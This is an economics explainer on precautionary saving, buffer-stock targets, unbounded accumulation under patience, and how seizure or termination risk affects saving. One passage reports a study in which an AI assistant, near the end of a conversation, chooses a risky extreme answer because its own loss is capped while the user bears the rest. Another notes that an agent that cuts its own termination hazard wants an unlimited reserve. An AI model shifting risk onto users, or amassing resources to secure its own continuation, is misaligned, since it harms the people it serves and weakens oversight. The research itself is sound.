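Uncertain income can also make consumption a concave function of wealth, as Carroll and Kimball showed in 1996 for HARA utility. If prudence falls with wealth, an agent facing risk cuts its consumption most when it is poor, so extra wealth raises its consumption more when it is poor than when it is rich. A CARA agent cuts its consumption by the same amount at every level of wealth, so its consumption function stays linear. By making the function concave, a later risk can strengthen an agent's response to a current one, much as a borrowing limit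 does.

But neither diminishing returns nor prudence guarantees a concave consumption function. Toda proves that, for prudent agents whose expected return on saving does not outweigh their discounting, consumption is concave in every saving problem only if 1/P is a concave function of consumption. Without that condition on returns, only HARA utility guarantees concavity. In his example, a prudent agent has marginal utility ln(1 + 1/c) and knows its future exactly, yet its consumption function is convex when beta times R is 2.

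An extra limit on borrowing does not always increase precautionary saving. If the quadratic agent had only 40 units on day one, it would want to borrow whether day two was certain or not. Since it can't, it consumes all 40 in both cases, so the uncertainty doesn't change its saving. A risk can also make a limit irrelevant. Carroll and colleagues describe a retired person with a guaranteed pension who would run savings down to zero if there were no risk of large medical bills. Because of that risk, the person keeps so much in savings that the ban on borrowing never matters. In general, they prove that an agent with positive and non-increasing prudence responds more strongly to a risk when it faces all its future risks and limits than when it faces none of them, unless it has already reached its limit today.

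### An agent that stops when its resources run out

Some agents cannot continue once their resources are gone, unlike a household that runs out of money but still receives its next pay. This can change their behaviour even if they have no diminishing returns.

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study such an agent with a model called a survival bandit. In each round the agent chooses an action with an uncertain reward that raises or lowers its budget. It tries only to maximize its expected total reward over a fixed number of rounds, so its utility is linear and it is risk-neutral. But if the budget reaches zero, the process stops, and the agent loses all future rewards but also escapes any part of the loss that its budget did not cover.

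Running out of resources would end the agent's chance of future gains, which gives it a reason to be careful. But it also limits how much the agent can lose, which gives it a reason to gamble.

In one example, an agent has $1 and chooses in each round between gaining $1 for certain and a coin flip that wins or loses $10. The flip is worth nothing on average, so an agent with plenty of money would never take it. But an agent with $1 and one round left should, because it has an even chance of finishing with $11 or nothing, an average of $5.50, while the certain dollar would leave it with $2. With three rounds left, the flip is still slightly better, averaging $6.875 against $6.50. With ten rounds left, the agent should take the certain dollar, because losing the flip would cost it nine more rounds of income.

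How much an extra dollar is worth to this agent depends on how much it already has. With one round left, the first dollar is worth $5.50, because without it the agent can't play. Each further dollar up to $8 is worth 50 cents, because the agent will gamble and may lose it. Each dollar beyond $8 is worth a full dollar. So the value function is steep, then shallow, then steeper again, even though the utility function is a straight line.

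Jarne Ornia and colleagues tried the game on five language models that are now out of date. The three reasoning models gambled in the three-round game and took the certain dollar in the ten-round game, while the other two took the certain dollar in both. When told to answer quickly, the reasoning models also took the certain dollar in the three-round game. This is weak evidence about how AI systems treat risk, because the researchers intended only a qualitative check and their prompt didn't say that a player who lost the flip would escape the rest of the debt. If the player still owes the money, the cautious answer is correct. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro made the right choice but counted the loss as $10, although it had only $1 to lose.

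The general results follow the same pattern. With a large enough budget, the agent picks the action with the highest expected reward. A budget that could absorb the worst possible loss in every remaining round is always enough, and the amount needed falls as the end approaches. With a small budget, the agent tends to choose whatever gives it the best chance of surviving if it has a long future ahead. If little time is left, it becomes risk-seeking, which here means choosing by the possible gains and ignoring how large the losses could be.

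In another example, an agent with linear reward builds up a reserve. An AI assistant's budget is the goodwill of its user, who leaves if it runs out. Asking the user for more detail always earns 1 unit. A moderate answer earns 10 units 90% of the time but otherwise loses 20, for an average of 7. An extreme answer earns 10 units 95% of the time but otherwise loses 100, for an average of 4.5. If the assistant has little goodwill and a long conversation ahead, it asks for more detail, giving up 6 units of expected reward each time to make its position safer. Once it has built up enough goodwill, it switches to moderate answers.

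If the same assistant has 10 units of goodwill and one answer left, it chooses the extreme answer. Because it can't lose more than 10 units, that answer is worth 9 on average and the moderate one only 8. The user, who would bear the whole loss, would be better off with the moderate answer. Raising the penalty for a disastrous answer from 100 to 1,000 would not change the assistant's choice, since it would still lose only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that a designer would have to increase the reward for a safe alternative instead.

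## How large does the reserve become, and does it stop growing?

The effect of a risk on saving depends on how rich the agent is. Suppose an agent has CRRA utility with γ = 2, and its consumption tomorrow averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 20. Its absolute prudence is 3/c, or 0.03, and half the variance is 200, so its precautionary premium is about 6 units. If its consumption averages 1,000 and the risk is unchanged, prudence is a tenth as large and the premium falls to 0.6. If the standard deviation also grows tenfold, to 200, the premium rises to about 60, which is again 6% of consumption.

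Wealth weakens the precautionary motive only if the risk does not grow with it. The owner of a business that becomes ten times larger probably faces swings that are ten times larger too. A safe reserve adds resources without adding risk, so each unit in it makes the next one a little less useful, which is why the reserve can stop growing.

For a CARA agent, prudence is the same at every level of wealth. With α = 0.01 and a standard deviation of 20, the premium is 2 units whether consumption averages 100 or 1,000. Toda gives an example of an in-between case, a utility function with absolute prudence of (γ + 1)/c + δ, where δ is a positive constant. If γ = 2 and δ = 0.01, the premium is about 8 units when consumption averages 100 and 2.6 when it averages 1,000, but it never drops below 2.

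Better prospects do not always reduce saving either. Light and Perlroth (2021), in *The Family of Alpha,[a,b] Stochastic Orders*, prove that sufficiently prudent agents save more when their income becomes both riskier and higher on average. For example, suppose an agent with 100 units today was certain to receive 100 tomorrow, but now has a 75% chance of 150 and a 25% chance of 50, which raises its average income to 125. With no discounting and no return on savings, a logarithmic agent still saves nothing, because the effects of the higher risk and the higher average cancel exactly, while the agent with γ = 2 saves about 5.5 units.

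### A reserve that stops growing

An agent with only two days saves on the first and spends everything on the second. An agent that expects to go on indefinitely can keep adding to its reserve, and whether it does depends mostly on its patience.

Suppose a logarithmic agent receives 100 units a day and can store them without loss or gain. It is impatient, with a beta of 0.95. Each day there is a 1% chance that the deliveries stop for good. After that, the agent must live on its reserve, and it does best by using 5% of what is left each day.

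While the deliveries continue, the agent can keep its reserve constant by using 100 units a day. At that rate, using one more unit today is worth 0.01. The table shows what the same unit is worth if the agent saves it.

| Reserve | Daily use if deliveries stop tomorrow | Value of an extra unit in that case | Value today of saving a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.200 | 0.0113 |
| 319 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.0100 |
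| 1,000 | 50 | 0.020 | 0.0096 |

The last column averages over both possibilities and multiplies by 0.95. With a reserve of 100, saving a unit is worth more than using it, so the agent uses fewer than 100 units and the reserve grows. With a reserve of 1,000, saving a unit is worth less than using it, so the agent uses more than 100 and the reserve shrinks. The agent's target is a reserve of about 319 units, slightly more than three days' deliveries, where saving a unit and using it are worth the same.

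All of this reserve is precautionary. The agent's income falls by 1% a day on average, because of the chance that the deliveries stop. If it knew for certain that they would shrink at that rate, it would hold no reserve, because it is impatient enough to want its consumption to fall by 5% a day and so would rather borrow.

A larger risk raises the target, though less than in proportion. If the chance of losing the deliveries is 5% a day, the target is about 974 units, roughly three times as high. Patience has a much stronger effect. With the original 1% risk, a beta of 0.99 raises the target to almost 5,000 units, and a beta of 0.999 raises it to about 91,000. (Part of the last figure is not precautionary, since an agent that patient would also save for a known decline.)

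Angus Deaton introduced the term "buffer stock saving" for this behaviour in 1991, in a study of impatient consumers who cannot borrow. In 1992, Christopher Carroll used numerical simulation to show that it can also arise when borrowing is allowed. He defined the target as the level at which an agent expects its ratio of resources to income to stay the same. In Carroll's model there is always a small chance of receiving no income, so an agent that finds zero consumption infinitely bad will never spend everything it has, even if it could borrow.

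### How impatient must the agent be?

If income has no trend and suffers only temporary shocks, a CRRA agent has a target reserve when beta times R is below 1. The condition is different if income grows. Carroll and Shanker (2025) derive it in *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving* for agents with γ above 1, a fixed return, and income that can suffer both temporary and permanent shocks.

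Their conditions use the factor

Φ = (beta × R)^(1/γ)

which is how fast the agent would choose to let its consumption grow if it faced no uncertainty. A Φ of 0.98, for example, means that consumption would fall by 2% a year. Let G be the average growth factor of permanent income, ψ a permanent shock that averages 1, and q the chance of receiving no income in a given year. An individual target exists if all four quantities in the table are below 1.

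The two right-hand columns are for an agent with γ = 2, beta = 0.98 and R = 1.04. Its income grows by 3% a year on average and has a 0.5% chance of being zero in any year. Each year, a permanent shock also raises or lowers its income, with equal probability, by 10% in one column and 20% in the other.

| Condition | Quantity | 10% shocks | 20% shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak return impatience | q^(1/γ) × Φ/R | 0.07 | 0.07 |
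| Finite value of autarky | beta × G^(1−γ) × E[ψ^(1−γ)] | 0.961 | 0.991 |
| Growth impatience | Φ/G | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Strong growth impatience | (Φ/G) × E[1/ψ] | 0.990 | 1.021 |

The first two conditions ensure that the problem has a sensible solution. Without weak return impatience, an agent with a very distant horizon might consume almost nothing. The second condition keeps total utility finite for an agent that consumes its permanent income every year. The last two compare the agent's patience with the growth of its income. Strong growth impatience is stricter because E[1/ψ] is above 1 whenever there are permanent shocks.

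This agent is patient by the usual standard, because beta times R is 1.019. With the 10% shocks, it still has a target, because its income grows faster than it would want its consumption to grow. The target is a ratio of resources to income, so the reserve itself keeps growing with income, by about 3% a year.

With the 20% shocks, strong growth impatience fails, so an individual target is no longer guaranteed. The ratio of resources to income can keep rising because bad permanent shocks shrink income. Carroll and Shanker show that a stronger precautionary motive is not the cause, since precaution against income risk becomes negligible for a very rich CRRA agent. Ordinary growth impatience still guarantees a weaker kind of stability. At some ratio of resources to income, the agent expects its total resources to grow at the same rate as its income.

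### When a patient agent never stops

The target in the delivery example grew rapidly as beta approached 1. If beta times R is at least 1 and nothing else restrains the agent, there may be no target. Chamberlain and Wilson (2000), in *Optimal Intertemporal Consumption under Uncertainty*, prove that under fairly general conditions such an agent's consumption eventually exceeds any limit, with probability one. If its income is bounded, its reserve must also grow without limit to pay for this consumption.

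Chamberlain and Wilson's agent lives forever and has a constant discount factor below 1. Its utility function is increasing, continuous, strictly concave and bounded both above and below. CARA utility meets these requirements, while CRRA utility is always unbounded in at least one direction. (They cite earlier work by Marilda Sotomayor that allows unbounded utility if income is drawn independently each period from the same distribution.) Income can follow almost any pattern, including trends and long runs of bad luck, as long as the expected future depends continuously on what has happened so far and the present value of future income is finite. The agent may face any borrowing limit it is certain to be able to respect. Chamberlain and Wilson make no assumption about u'''.

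If beta times R is above 1, the only other requirement is that the agent is certain to receive some income at some point. If beta times R is exactly 1, its income must also stay uncertain. Formally, for some fixed ε above zero, the discounted total of present and future income must have more than an ε chance of falling outside any given range of width ε, at every date and after any history. For bounded income, it is enough that the variance of this total never falls below some fixed positive number. If the uncertainty gradually disappears, consumption can in some cases settle at a finite level.

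#### The supermartingale argument

As before, V'(a) is the value of one more unit to an agent that has a units. The agent can always store the unit for a period, so

V'(aₜ) ≥ beta × R × E[V'(aₜ₊₁)]

where the average is over everything that might happen next. The two sides are equal unless the agent would like to borrow more than it can.

If beta times R is 1, the expected value of an extra unit tomorrow is never higher than its value today. A random sequence with this property is called a supermartingale. Joseph Doob proved that a supermartingale that is never negative converges to a finite limit with probability one, just as a decreasing sequence of positive numbers does.

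If beta times R is above 1, the same theorem applies to V'(aₜ) multiplied by (beta × R)ᵗ. This product converges to a finite value even though (beta × R)ᵗ grows without limit, so V'(aₜ) must shrink to zero. Marginal utility, u'(c), is never larger than V', so it also shrinks to zero. Because more consumption always raises this agent's utility, marginal utility can shrink to zero only if consumption grows without limit.

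When beta times R is exactly 1, the theorem alone does not rule out a limit above zero. If V' settled at a positive value, the agent's consumption would settle too, at the level with that marginal utility. But an agent that consumes a nearly constant amount out of an uncertain income will almost never break exactly even, because the uncertainty never fades and there is always at least a fixed chance of ending up away from the break-even point. If its income turned out too low, its debts would eventually exceed any borrowing limit, so it can't be following such a plan. If its income turned out higher, its reserve would grow without limit.

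But an agent with a huge reserve would not keep its consumption constant, because its utility is bounded. If utility in each period lies between 0 and 1 and beta is 0.95, the agent's total discounted utility can't exceed 20. Its value function is concave, so with a reserve of a, the value of an extra unit, V', can't exceed 20/a. As the reserve grows, V' must therefore fall to zero in this case as well, which contradicts the assumption that it settled at a positive value. So consumption grows without limit.

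#### The same agent with a certain income

If the agent knows its future income and beta times R is 1, its consumption never falls and generally levels off. Suppose beta is 0.95, R is 1/0.95, and the agent receives 150 and 50 units on alternate days, starting with 150. It consumes about 101.3 units every day. It saves 48.7 on each good day, which becomes 51.3 with interest, and spends all of that the next day, so its reserve never gets any larger.

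If a coin flip instead decides each day whether the agent receives 150 or 50, its average income is still 100 and it is just as patient, but its reserve eventually exceeds any fixed amount.

Chamberlain and Wilson call it a bit misleading to explain this result by saying that risk-averse agents save more when the future is uncertain. In their counterexample, an agent with quadratic utility has a finite planning horizon, and its income each period is its previous income multiplied by an independent random factor averaging 1. The agent consumes what it receives. Greater uncertainty doesn't change its consumption, which has no tendency to rise. They admit that they can't explain their own result without relying on the convergence theorem.

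#### How fast the reserve grows

The theorem does not show how long this takes, but the precautionary premium gives a rough idea. When beta times R is 1 and borrowing limits do not bind, the agent chooses consumption so that u'(cₜ) equals the average of u'(cₜ₊₁). Average consumption tomorrow is then higher than consumption today by exactly the premium, by the definition of the premium.

The reserve of a logarithmic agent with the coin-flip income has no limit in theory, but it may stay quite modest within any realistic period. Once fairly rich, such an agent can spread a surprise of 50 units over the rest of its life, changing its daily consumption by only about 2.5. This small risk has a premium of about 0.03 when the agent consumes 200 units a day, and about 0.006 when it consumes 1,000. With premiums this small, the agent would take something like 50,000 days, on average, to get from 200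 units a day to 1,000.

A CARA agent's growth doesn't slow down in this way. With α = 0.01, its premium for the same small risk is about 0.03 units a day however much it has. It therefore accumulates faster than the logarithmic agent above 200 units a day, even though only the CARA agent's utility is bounded.

Some CARA agents accumulate forever even though they are impatient. If the shocks to consumption are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the model allows negative consumption, average consumption changes each period by

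ln(beta × R)/α + ½ασ²

The first term is the effect of impatience and the second is the precautionary premium. Suppose α is 0.01 and the agent's income receives a permanent shock each year with a standard deviation of 20 units. The premium is then 2 units. If beta times R is 0.99, impatience subtracts 1 unit, so consumption rises by about 1 unit a year indefinitely. With a return of 2%, the agent adds about 50 units to its savings every year to pay for this. If beta times R is 0.97, impatience subtracts 3 units, so consumption falls by about 1 unit a year. Neither agent has a target level of wealth, because wealth does not weaken its precautionary motive.

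Even when consumption cannot be negative, impatience alone does not guarantee that a reserve stops growing. Chamberlain and Wilson mention a 1977 example by Jack Schechtman and Vera Escudero in which consumption grows without limit although beta times R is below 1 and income is independent from one period to the next. The same work gives a condition on the utility function that rules this out.

A constant risk of termination works much like extra discounting, so it can turn an otherwise patient agent into an impatient one.

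### When discounting and returns are random

An agent's return on saving, R, and the weight it gives to the future, beta, may both change from one period to the next. Beta times R might then be above 1 in some periods and below 1 in others, so we need to know which average matters.

Chamberlain and Wilson find that consumption grows without limit if returns follow a stable random pattern, the average of the logarithm, E[ln(beta × R)], is above zero, and the agent is certain to receive some income at some point. Its income need not be uncertain. If this average is exactly zero, and returns vary enough without depending too strongly on the distant past, consumption still eventually exceeds any given level, though it may fall back again.

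Toda's 2026 work uses a different average. He defines "conditional impatience" as the requirement that, at every date and given everything known by then,

Eₜ[betaₜ₊₁ × Rₜ₊₁] ≤ 1

This allows beta times R to be above 1 in some outcomes, as long as its average is at most 1. The ordinary average is never below the geometric average, so a conditionally impatient agent can't meet the growth condition, which requires a positive average logarithm. But an agent can fail to meet either condition. Suppose beta times R takes one of two values with equal probability, independently each period.

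| Possible values of beta × R | Ordinary average | Average logarithm | Which condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 or 0.7 | 1.00 | −0.047 | Conditional impatience |
| 1.4 or 0.7 | 1.05 | −0.010 | Neither |
| 1.5 or 0.7 | 1.10 | 0.024 | Unlimited growth |

Toda's theorem about concave consumption functions restricts returns by assuming conditional impatience. Under this assumption, a concave 1/P is both necessary and sufficient for the consumption function to be concave. His proof allows discounting, returns, income and borrowing limits to all be random and to depend on one another in any way. Richard Suen's earlier proof, from 2011, assumed a constant discount factor and a safe return, and showed only that a concave 1/P is sufficient.

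Toda's theorem is about the shape of spending over a finite horizon, so it does not show that a reserve has a target. Whether a reserve grows depends on how much the agent spends in total. With a concave consumption function, a rich agent saves more of each extra unit than a poor one, which could suggest that the reserve has no target but does not prove it.

### When many agents save at once

The return on saving depends on how much the whole economy saves, though a single saver hardly affects it. Rao Aiyagari studied this in a model where many households face separate risks to their earnings and can't insure against them. Braun explains the mechanism in a set of lecture notes, *Consumption-Savings Under Uncertainty Cont. (Again)*. Households lend their savings to firms, which use them as capital. Extra saving gives firms more capital, which makes each further unit less productive, so the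 return falls.

Without uncertainty, the economy settles where the return equals the households' rate of impatience, so that beta times R is 1. With uncertain earnings, households would try to accumulate wealth without limit at that return, and firms could not use that much capital, so the return has to fall below the rate of impatience. Stachurski and Toda used Chamberlain and Wilson's result to prove in 2019 that beta times R can't exceed 1 in a stable economy of this kind if average wealth is finite.

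A modest fall in the return can be enough. Suppose capital earns 36% of output and 8% of it wears out each year. With the standard production function in Braun's notes, the capital stock is about 15% larger when the return is 3% than when it is 4%. The economy must then save 26.2% of its output to replace worn-out capital, up from 24%.

Aiyagari's own estimates are of similar size. In Aiyagari (1993), *Uninsured Idiosyncratic Risk and Aggregate Saving*, the working paper for his 1994 article, precautionary saving raises the aggregate saving rate by less than 3 percentage points for moderate and plausible parameter values. The effect is much larger if earnings are very variable and bad years tend to follow one another. Madanizadeh (2019), in *Aiyagari Paper*, lecture slides on the article, reports Aiyagari's estimate for that case as 7 to 14 percentage points. Cozzi (2011), in *Precautionary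 Savings and Wealth Inequality*, varied the model's parameters widely and found that precautionary saving increases the saving rate by at most 11%, which would raise a rate of 24% to about 26.6%.

Reserves can still matter a lot to the households that hold them, even though the effect on total saving is small. Madanizadeh reports that in one of Aiyagari's examples, being able to build up and run down savings cuts the variability of a household's consumption by about half. Compared with having no way to save, the benefit is worth about 14% of average consumption. Much of this benefit comes from moving resources between good and bad years, with some households adding to their reserves while others draw on theirs.

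The direction of the total effect also depends on what is uncertain. Angeletos (2007), in *Uninsured Idiosyncratic Investment Risk and Aggregate Saving*, finds that when people face uninsured risk to their investments instead of their wages, the economy usually ends up with less capital, even though the return is also lower.

The fall in the return limits accumulation only because there are many savers and all are equally patient. If one agent discounted the future less than everyone else, the return that keeps the others at their targets could still leave that agent with a beta times R of 1 or more. It would then keep accumulating, at least until its own holdings were large enough to push the return down further.

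## Which threats make an agent save more, and which make it save less?

Savings help a worker who might lose income, but not Marshall's peasant, who might lose the savings themselves. Savings also don't help if the threat ends the agent's existence. The table shows how each kind of threat affects an agent that has CRRA utility and can't influence the threat.

| What is at risk | Effect on saving |
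|---|---|
| Future income | Raises it |
| The return on savings | Raises it if γ is above 1 and the agent has no other later income |
| Part of the reserve | Raises it under the same condition |
| The whole reserve | Lowers it |
| The agent's existence | Lowers it |

### Risky returns

Suppose an agent has y₀ today and will have nothing tomorrow except its savings, which earn an uncertain return R. With no discounting, it maximizes

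u(y₀ − s) + E[u(R × s)]

One more unit saved brings R units tomorrow, each worth u'(R × s), so the best choice satisfies

u'(y₀ − s) = E[R × u'(R × s)]

With risky income, the agent saved more if u' was convex. Here it saves more if R × u'(R × s) is a convex function of R. Writing c for R × s, the second derivative of that function is

s × [2u''(c) + c × u'''(c)]

Since u'' is negative, this is positive exactly when relative prudence, c × P, is above 2. Risky returns therefore raise saving if relative prudence exceeds 2. For large risks, it has to exceed 2 over the whole range of outcomes. Georgescu and Kinnunen (2019), in *The interest rate for saving as a possibilistic risk*, credit this result to Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz. A CRRA agent has relative prudence γ + 1, so risky returns raise its saving if γ is above 1.

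The two terms in the bracket have opposite effects on saving. A saved unit returns the most when the agent's savings have done well and the agent needs it least, which makes saving less attractive. But a prudent agent also wants to save more in case the return is bad. Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger (2008), in *Changes in risk and the demand for saving*, call these the substitution effect and the precautionary effect. Risky income involves only the precautionary effect, so any degree of prudence is enough to make the agent save more.

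Each agent in the next table has 100 units today and no other income. Its savings will either grow or shrink by 50%, with equal probability. If savings were certain to keep their value, all five agents would save 50 units.

| Utility | Relative prudence | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| CRRA, γ = 0.5 | 1.5 | 48.3 |
| Logarithmic | 2 | 50 |
| CRRA, γ = 2 | 3 | 53.6 |
| CRRA, γ = 3 | 4 | 56.6 |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | 0.5 at 50 units | 45.4 |

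The CARA agent's relative prudence is αc, which exceeds 2 only when consumption is above 200 units. If it had 1,000 units today instead of 100, it would save about 575, compared with 500 if the return were certain. So this agent, whose utility is bounded, responds to risky returns by saving less when poor and more when rich.

Other income weakens the case for saving more. If savings provide only a share of later consumption, the agent saves more only when relative prudence times that share exceeds 2. An agent that gets half its later consumption from savings therefore saves more only if its γ is above 3, and a logarithmic agent with any other later income always saves less.

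The condition on γ is also less about risk than it seems, because γ in the standard model measures both dislike of risk and resistance to uneven consumption over time. Kimball and Weil separated the two, using γ for the first and ρ for the second. For an agent with γ = 2, the gamble between growing and shrinking by 50% is as good as a sure return of 0.75, so the agent behaves exactly as if its savings were certain to lose a quarter of their value. Whether it then saves more depends only on ρ. It saves 53.6 units with ρ = 2, as in the table, but only 42.9 with ρ = 0.5.

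Selden and Wei (2018), in *Capital Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about agents that can choose between a safe asset and a risky one. They find that prudence is largely irrelevant to how much such an agent saves in total, but their condition for saving more is the opposite. An agent that is free to ignore the risky asset can only gain from access to it, and with the usual utility functions it responds to this better opportunity by saving more if ρ is below 1. Selden and Wei also object to calling this saving precautionary, because the agent creates the risk by investing. They would keep the word for extra holdings of the safe asset, and in one of their examples the agent adds to those only if ρ is unrealistically low, at about 0.2.

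### Losing the reserve

Consider again the logarithmic agent with 100 units today and either 150 or 50 tomorrow, which saves 11.24 units. Now add a chance q that thieves take its whole reserve overnight, though not tomorrow's income. A saved unit is then useful only with probability 1 − q, so the condition for the best choice becomes

u'(100 − s) = (1 − q) × E[u'(y₁ + s)]

The agent saves 7.03 units when q is 10% but nothing when q is 25%, even though its income is just as uncertain and it is just as prudent in both cases.

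Most of the fall in saving comes from the lower average return. If the agent were certain to lose 10% of its reserve, it would save 7.46 units, so uncertainty about the theft reduces saving by only another 0.4. If the agent divides its reserve between two hiding places, each with an independent 10% risk of theft, it saves 7.25 units.

Partial seizure can have the opposite effect. Suppose an agent with γ = 2 has 100 units today and no other income, and would save 50 if its reserve were safe. If it has a 10% chance of losing half the reserve, it saves 51.2. If it has the same chance of losing nine tenths, it saves 58.0. It saves more because it would be desperate after such a loss, and each extra unit saved would leave it with a little more. If the seizure would take everything, extra saving could not help, so this reason for saving more disappears.

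In general, the threat of a small seizure makes an agent save more when γ times the share of later consumption that comes from savings is above 1. This partly answers the question about Marshall's peasant. He has reason to store more if he lives mostly on a small store and expects raiders to leave some of it. If they usually take everything, or if he has other sources of food, he might as well consume what he has.

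### Threats to the agent's existence

The arithmetic of total seizure also applies to termination. If the agent has a chance q of ceasing to exist before tomorrow and cares about nothing that happens afterward, a saved unit is useful only with probability 1 − q. The agent saves 7.03 units when q is 10% and nothing when q is 25%.

The two threats have different effects at higher values of q. An agent that faces only theft has no reason to borrow, because theft doesn't remove debts. Termination cancels them, so an agent with a 40% chance of termination would borrow 8 units if the lender did not charge for the risk of not being repaid.

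Agents that face separate risks of termination can also pool them. Suppose many agents contribute to a fund that is divided among the survivors. If each agent faces a 10% risk, each survivor receives 1.11 units for every unit it contributed, and the logarithmic agent contributes 10.6 units, almost as much as it would save with no threat. But pooling can't work against a threat that would destroy all the members at once.

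*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) distinguishes individual death from human extinction. People can hedge against their own deaths, partially or fully, by having children who will use what they leave. Extinction also removes the heirs, so the risk of it always adds to the rate at which people discount the future. Similarly, any agent whose goals outlast it should discount for the chance that its reserve becomes useless to those goals. That chance may be much smaller than the chance of the agent's own termination.

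#### From unlimited to limited accumulation

A constant yearly chance of termination can make a patient agent aim for a target reserve instead of accumulating without limit. Suppose beta is 0.97 and R is 1.05. Their product is about 1.02, so by Chamberlain and Wilson's theorem an agent that fits the theorem's assumptions accumulates without limit. If the agent also has a 5% chance of termination each year, it weights next year's utility by 0.97 × 0.95, and the product falls to about 0.97. The agent now has a target reserve, provided it has CRRA utility and its income has no trend and only temporary shocks. Any hazard above about 1.8% a year has the same effect because it brings the product below 1.

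This holds only if the agent cannot change the hazard. If it could buy defences that cut the hazard from 5% to 1%, the product would rise again to about 1.01, and its reserve would no longer have a limit. An agent that lowers its own hazard therefore becomes more patient and wants a larger reserve.

Growiec and Prettner argue that extinction risk makes people more impatient, so a greater threat gives them less incentive to invest in avoiding it. They think this helps explain why humanity spends too little on preventing climate change, pandemics and disasters from advanced AI. For example, suppose each year of existence is worth 1 unit of utility and beta is 0.97. An agent with a 5% yearly hazard can expect a discounted total of 12.7 units, while one with a 1% hazard can expect 25.2. The agent in greater danger has less future utility to protect, so taking one percentage point off this year's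 hazard is worth about half as much to it.

But this holds only for small steps. Removing the hazard for good would bring either agent up to 33.3 units, a gain of 20.6 for the agent in greater danger and 8.1 for the other. In this example at least, an agent facing a more severe threat has less reason to reduce the hazard slightly but more reason to remove it completely.

#### Saving and the fear of nuclear war

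The Cold War provides some evidence on how people respond to threats of this kind. Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, proposed that changes in the perceived danger of a catastrophic war had influenced US saving since 1945, because people who expected a shorter future would be less willing to put off consumption. He tested this by adding measures of the perceived threat to a standard equation for the saving rate. One measure was based on the setting of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' Doomsday Clock.

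Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys from April and October 1990 because national figures can't show whether the people who feared nuclear war were the ones who saved less. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be adding to their savings rather than drawing them down, and they planned to save less relative to what they were already saving. The relationship remained after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

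At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least 50%. By 1989, that share had fallen to 29%. A 50% chance over ten years is about 6.7% a year, which is more than enough to make the patient agent above impatient if it expected to die in the war.

Both studies find the lower saving that the theory predicts, but neither is strong evidence that fear caused it. National saving rates depend on many things that also changed over those decades, and public fear of war rose and fell only a few times. In the surveys, a gloomy or fatalistic person might both expect war and neglect to save, and the psychological controls may not have fully captured this. The theory also predicts lower saving under both termination and seizure, and neither study can separate the two, since a nuclear war would destroy bank accounts and houses as well as their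 owners.

By contrast, climate change threatens income more than life for most people in rich countries. Using UK survey data, Hannah Roemer finds that people who are more concerned about climate change save more. The two results suggest that people respond to what a threat would damage and not just to how frightening it is, but the studies differ in too many ways to test this properly.

### Making a loss smaller or less likely

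Saving doesn't change the risk itself, but in 1972 Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker analysed two ways to do so. Self-insurance makes a loss smaller if it happens, and self-protection makes the loss less likely. In *Prevention and precaution*, Courbage, Rey and Treich give sprinklers and seat belts as examples of self-insurance, and stronger doors and window bars as examples of self-protection. Good brakes do both, since they prevent some accidents and make others less severe.

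In the basic model, a more risk-averse agent always spends more on self-insurance, such as sprinklers. The agent pays for sprinklers whether or not there is a fire but benefits only if there is one, so buying them moves resources from the good outcome to the bad one. If the sprinklers might fail, a more risk-averse agent won't necessarily buy more, because the worst outcome is then to have paid for them and lost the house anyway. For the same reason, a more risk-averse agent won't necessarily save more if someone might seize its reserve.

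#### Why a prudent agent may refuse protection

Self-protection is harder to predict. *The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) gives the example of an agent with 200 units and a 65% chance of losing 100. The agent can cut this chance to 35% by spending 30 units. Either way, it has 135 units on average, with the same variance.

A logarithmic agent refuses the protection because it values its position at a sure 127.5 units without it and only 124.6 with it. The quadratic agent from earlier sections is indifferent, and the cubic agent, which is not prudent, accepts. The choices differ because protection can fail, which leaves the agent with 70 units instead of 100 because it has also paid the 30. Prudent agents dislike making the worst outcome worse more than other agents do.

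Eeckhoudt and Gollier (2005), in *The impact of prudence on optimal prevention*, conclude that prudence and prevention "tend to be opponents rather than allies". Their clearest result is that if a risk-neutral agent would spend enough on prevention to reduce the probability of a loss to exactly one half, every prudent agent would spend less. At that point, spending slightly less barely changes the variance, but it leaves the agent with more wealth to face the risk.

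Risk aversion usually favours protection against unlikely losses. If the logarithmic agent with 200 units has a 5% chance of losing 100, it will pay up to 1.33 units to reduce the chance to 4%, although this lowers its average loss by only 1 unit. But whether a threat counts as unlikely depends on the length of time considered. Peter works out that an American home has about a 1% chance of a burglary in a year and almost 14% over 15 years. If the yearly chance is 5%, the cumulative chance passes 50% in the fourteenth year.

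#### Paying before the risk arrives

In these examples, the agent pays for protection out of the same wealth that is at risk. But people usually fit a lock well before any burglary. In *Optimal prevention and prudence in a two-period model*, Menegatti (2009) found that paying in advance reverses the effect of prudence.

Suppose the agent has 165 units today and will have 200 tomorrow, again with a 65% chance of losing 100. It can pay 30 today to cut that chance to 35%. Paying changes its holdings from 165 today and an average of 135 tomorrow to 135 today and an average of 165 tomorrow. The logarithmic agent now accepts, because it pays today, when its wealth is certain, and has more on average tomorrow, when its wealth is uncertain. The quadratic agent is still indifferent, and the cubic agent refuses.

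The reversal depends on the agent having no other way to move resources to the risky day. If the logarithmic agent can also save and borrow, it declines the protection and saves about 21 units instead. About 15 make up for tomorrow's lower average, and the other 6 are precautionary. Peter proved in 2017 that Eeckhoudt and Gollier's results hold again once the agent can save. Saving leaves less money today to pay for protection and makes a loss less painful.

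Heinzel and Peter (2022), in *Precautionary motives with multiple instruments*, calculated how an agent responds to riskier income when it can use saving, self-insurance and self-protection together. The agent still tends to save more, but its use of the other two depends heavily on which other instruments are available. Greater income risk can reduce self-protection because the agent is already saving more. An observer who looked only at self-protection, such as the agent's locks, might therefore conclude that the agent was imprudent when it had prepared by saving instead.

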